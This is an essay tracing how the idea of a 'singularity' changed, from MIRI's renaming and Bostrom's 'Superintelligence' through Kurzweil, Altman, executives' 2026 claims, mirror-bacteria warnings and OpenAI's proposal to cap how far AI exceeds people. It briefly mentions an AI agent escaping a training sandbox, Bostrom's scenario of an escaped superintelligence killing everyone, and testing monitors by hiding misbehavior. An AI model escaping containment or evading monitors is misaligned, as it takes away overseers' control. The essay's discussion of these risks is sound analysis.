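Several readers thought he had attacked the wrong people. One pointed out that his definition of a believer came from a declaration Yudkowsky had written ten years earlier, as a teenager, and had since disowned. The same reader found it unfair to accuse one group both of assuming that the singularity would be good and of arrogantly thinking that careful work could make it good, since anyone who assumed the first would have no reason to do the work. Another reader replied that far more people had learned of the idea from Kurzweil's books than from the institute, and that most of these fans simply wanted the singularity to come. Both readers were probably right about the group they had in mind. The institute was trying to warn people about a danger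 using a word that most of its audience associated with immortality.

### Why the institute changed its name

In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a company that runs courses on new technology, and agreed to change its own name so that people would not confuse the two organizations. In January 2013 it announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013). Its mission was still to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

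The sale explains why the institute had to drop its old name, but it chose the new one for other reasons. Researchers had told the institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded "too narrow or 'partisan.'" They also warned that an organization's work changes over time, so its name should be general. The new name did not explain what the institute did. Some supporters might object to this, but the institute's market research suggested it was an advantage. The name also suited the institute's "shifting priorities toward more technical research". When MIRI (2013) opened its new website in February, it described a turn away from "movement-building".

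Yudkowsky was blunter on his own site. He wrote that "singularity" had a much narrower meaning when the institute was founded but had since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations", and that the kind he worked on had little to do with Moore's law. He advised readers to "forget the word", then explained Good's intelligence explosion.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gave similar reasons for avoiding the term. People had used it confusedly in many senses, and it had gathered "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of those meanings were irrelevant to his argument, so he preferred "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence". He also distanced himself from Kurzweil's method, writing that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises". He distrusted predicted dates too, observing that twenty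 years is a convenient distance for a prediction because it is soon enough to attract attention and about as long as the forecaster's career has left to run.

Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" but kept much of the older discussion. He quoted Good's famous passage, described Hanson's growth modes (though he said he put little weight on them), and wrote that fairly minor changes in the brain had produced a great leap in human ability. Vinge and Yudkowsky had also used this comparison with the rise of humans, and it has the same weaknesses in Bostrom's work. Dropping the word did not fix them, but it let readers judge the claim about machine intelligence without having to accept Kurzweil's dates or his hope of living forever.

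The role of molecular manufacturing also changed. In 2002 Bostrom had feared that malicious people might misuse it. In one of the book's scenarios, a superintelligence that has already escaped human control uses nanofactories to produce the weapons that kill everyone. The argument about AI depends little on whether nanofactories are possible, because engineered germs could take their place.

### Kurzweil's sequel and Altman's gentle version

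Kurzweil never stopped using the word. In his 2005 book, he predicted that AI would match human intelligence around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune 2026). His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates. It also keeps the nanobots, which he now expects to connect people's brains to computers over the internet during the 2030s. He still describes the singularity as a smooth curve followed by a merger. He asks readers to look after their health until medicine can add more than a year to life expectancy every year, which he thinks diligent people could benefit from by about 2030. He includes a chapter on dangers and supports work on defenses and AI safety, but he treats the merger as something to prepare for and doesn't suggest that people might collectively decline it.

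Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also used the word in Kurzweil's sense, but left out the nanobots. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay published in June 2025, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). He argued that progress looks vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back, "but it's one smooth curve." He expected wonders to become routine, and people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes.

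The Summit's organizers had used the same image of an event horizon for the point where forecasts fail. Altman said that humanity had passed it, yet he forecast the next ten years. The image better fits his view that living through the singularity will feel "impressive but manageable," because physicists expect that someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon. But that person could never get out again, and Altman did not discuss whether people could still change course.

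Altman's forecasts for the near future were cautious. He thought that systems able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and they did, producing hundreds of mathematical proofs. He suggested that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He also imagined people building the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, after which the robots would run the mines, trucks and factories needed to make more. Together they would form a replicator, like those in the nanotechnology debate but at the scale of a whole economy. A million robots would become eight billion after 13 doublings, which would take 13 years at one doubling a year or 13 months at one a month. Altman did not give a doubling time, so his remark that progress would "obviously be quite different" could describe either a fast industrial boom or growth that no government could keep up with.

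Altman proposed first solving the alignment problem, meaning making AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want in the long run. The next step was to make superintelligence cheap and spread it widely, so that no person, company or country had too much of it. He left readers little to do except adapt and begin discussing what limits society should set. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing his views but accused him of trying to convince people that everything would be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine." The complaint is fair about the essay's emphasis. Altman gave alignment one sentence and spent most of the essay on the benefits, even though the second step would spread a dangerous technology as widely as possible if the first failed.

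### "As of January 1st"

By the end of 2026 several executives had announced that the singularity had begun. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payment company Stripe, were the most specific. They told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st" and that they had been operating on that basis since. Kahn (2026) collected similar statements by Elon Musk, Altman and Jack Clark of Anthropic in *Welcome to the singularity*, a *Fortune* article of 21 November. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was a little more careful and placed humanity "in the foothills".

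Kahn defined the singularity as a turning point when AI drives technological change faster than people can keep up. This is milder than Vinge's meaning, because people can fall behind without the arrival of anything more intelligent than they are, as many did in the industrial revolution. It is also easier to observe. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers by an AI model, addressing more than 370 open problems, and some mathematicians expected to need months or even years to understand them. By Kahn's definition, the singularity had reached mathematics but not house building. The word had once meant a single break in history, and it now described a change that happens to one profession at a time.

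Stripe's own evidence is weaker. The number of companies formed through its Atlas service more than doubled, new sign-ups rose by 50 percent, and the typical new customer earned 50 percent more than one at the same stage a year earlier. But an analysis of Census Bureau data found only 20 percent more one-person firms since 2025 and hardly any change in larger ones, so much of Stripe's growth may come from the kinds of founder it attracts. Even the full increase would show that AI helps one person do the work of several, which is an important economic change but little evidence of superhuman minds. The Collisons used year-on-year sales figures as evidence of what Vinge had described as "the point where our models must be discarded", but such comparisons work only while the old models still apply.

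Kahn advised companies to rethink their organization, their security and what they offer customers. He acknowledged a feeling that the technology was moving too fast to control, and reported that Musk and Altman had both talked about people eventually having to merge with computers as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. Kurzweil wanted the same merger, but for longer and richer lives rather than for safety.

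### Mirror bacteria, one step at a time

Biologists have meanwhile warned of a self-replicating danger without relying on any theory of accelerating progress. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against mirror bacteria, basing their case on the shapes of molecules. Proteins and DNA can each exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms, and its internal chemistry would work just as well.

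The warning depends on a chain of claims that other scientists can check separately. The first is that the mirror bacterium could find food. It could not digest most ordinary proteins and sugars. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no left or right form, and ordinary bacteria can grow on them in the laboratory. A mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium would need only light, carbon dioxide and minerals.

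A mirror bacterium must also escape the immune system. Immune cells recognize many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and they produce strong antibody responses partly by cutting up foreign proteins and displaying the pieces. The enzymes that do the cutting barely work on mirror proteins. In 1993 researchers injected animals with a small protein and its mirror image, and only the ordinary version produced a good antibody response. The last claim is that viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not multiply inside mirror bacteria, and that microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest the mirror kind.

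The first claim is the easiest to dispute, because nutrients without a left or right form are scarce in many places and mirror bacteria might grow too slowly to do much harm. Some antibiotics, including ciprofloxacin, are identical to their own mirror images and should work on both kinds of bacteria, but doctors can't give them to every wild animal and plant. The group concluded that the damage might be irreversible, and asked funders not to support attempts to make mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe.

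This is a much narrower request than Joy's. Chemists could still make mirror molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where to set the limit, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror enzymes, argued in *Nature* that fear of an organism that is still far off should not stop research on molecules that can't reproduce. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, which would make mirror proteins cheaply but also remove one of the largest obstacles to creating a mirror cell.

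These disagreements are much more productive than the ones about gray goo because they don't depend on believing a predicted date. A biologist who doubts the claim about food can get useful evidence, without making anything dangerous, by measuring how fast ordinary bacteria grow on glycerol in seawater.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on institutions

AI is harder to treat this way, because it has many uses and nobody can list all the ways it might do harm. One response is to study the society that has to cope with AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that utopians and pessimists both tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species". They compared it to electricity and the internet instead. Their objection applies to Hans Moravec's comparison of robots to invading mammals.

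In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organization and placed opinions about AI on a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. Many heads of AI companies score high on the first and low on the second because they expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people score high only on the second, and defend existing professions and rules as they are. Kapoor and his colleagues want to take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously.

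Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a skeptic answers that clinical trials take years no matter what a computer discovers. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the skeptic about the delay, but think the skeptic should also ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe, perhaps by replacing some tests with simulations. Joseph Kennedy made a similar argument to Congress in 2007, that daily life changes more slowly than science. He used it to reassure his readers, whereas Kapoor and colleagues think people have to fix the slow institutions.

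They expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend entirely on how companies train their models or on keeping the models from people who would misuse them. They call resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected defense. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is safer from hackers, whether or not they use AI. Such preparation is useful on almost any forecast, which is a large advantage because forecasts about AI differ so widely.

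Resilience works only when something is left to recover and the harm comes slowly enough for people to respond. The scientists asked colleagues not to create mirror bacteria because they doubted that either condition would hold. Kapoor and his colleagues favor a broad set of defenses and could accept a ban in such a case, but someone would first have to identify the danger.

Their argument about obstacles is also weakest inside the AI companies. A new drug has to pass through trials, regulators and doctors, but a company that finds a better way to train models can start using it within days. If AI can automate AI research, the technology could improve greatly before any hospital changes its procedures. Kapoor and his colleagues have begun testing whether AI can do this research. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents had written, though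 AI does much better on tasks whose answers a computer can check. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. The slow pace they expect depends heavily on the outcome.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree not to let superintelligence get too far ahead of people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they gave keeping people in control as the reason both to continue building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Under the proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before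 passing each limit.

In his 2025 essay, Altman proposed solving alignment and then sharing superintelligence as widely as possible. In 2026 he and Brockman argued that solving alignment might not be enough, because even with a perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A person who cannot follow an adviser's reasoning can only accept or refuse the advice, and refusing gets harder each time the adviser turns out to be right.

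Vinge had started from nearly the same premise in 1993, but he expected competition to make the event unavoidable. Altman and Brockman also see competition as a problem, and they argue for shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind. After an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a leading company can stop for a while on its own, though Vinge would have expected the competitive disadvantage to keep it from doing so often.

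An agreement would need a measure of capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, had reported a week earlier that Jakub Pachocki wanted to use perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N pieces of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives every correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is a single number. OpenAI calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ".

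A limit on how far AI may exceed people must specify the human level, but no point on this scale corresponds to it. A fall in perplexity from 4 to 3.5 does not show whether a model has improved from a good engineer's level to a great one's. Training a model to reason step by step can also greatly improve its mathematics while barely changing how well it predicts ordinary text, so two models with equal scores might differ widely in what they can do.

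Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a better criterion because it concerns control directly. People can also test it by hiding misbehavior in a model's work and checking whether the monitors find it. But the limit might differ between models. A company whose model writes out its reasoning could safely go further than one whose model reasons silently, even if both models have the same perplexity.

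They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The details are unsettled even within OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), Altman told the *New York Times* in November that he and Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards. OpenAI's earlier statement *AI progress and recommendations* had compared shared safety standards to building codes and fire standards. Cities wrote many of those codes after learning from fires what to forbid, and they employ inspectors who can close a building. The AI companies so far have no inspectors, and they would have to agree on their limits before an accident happens.
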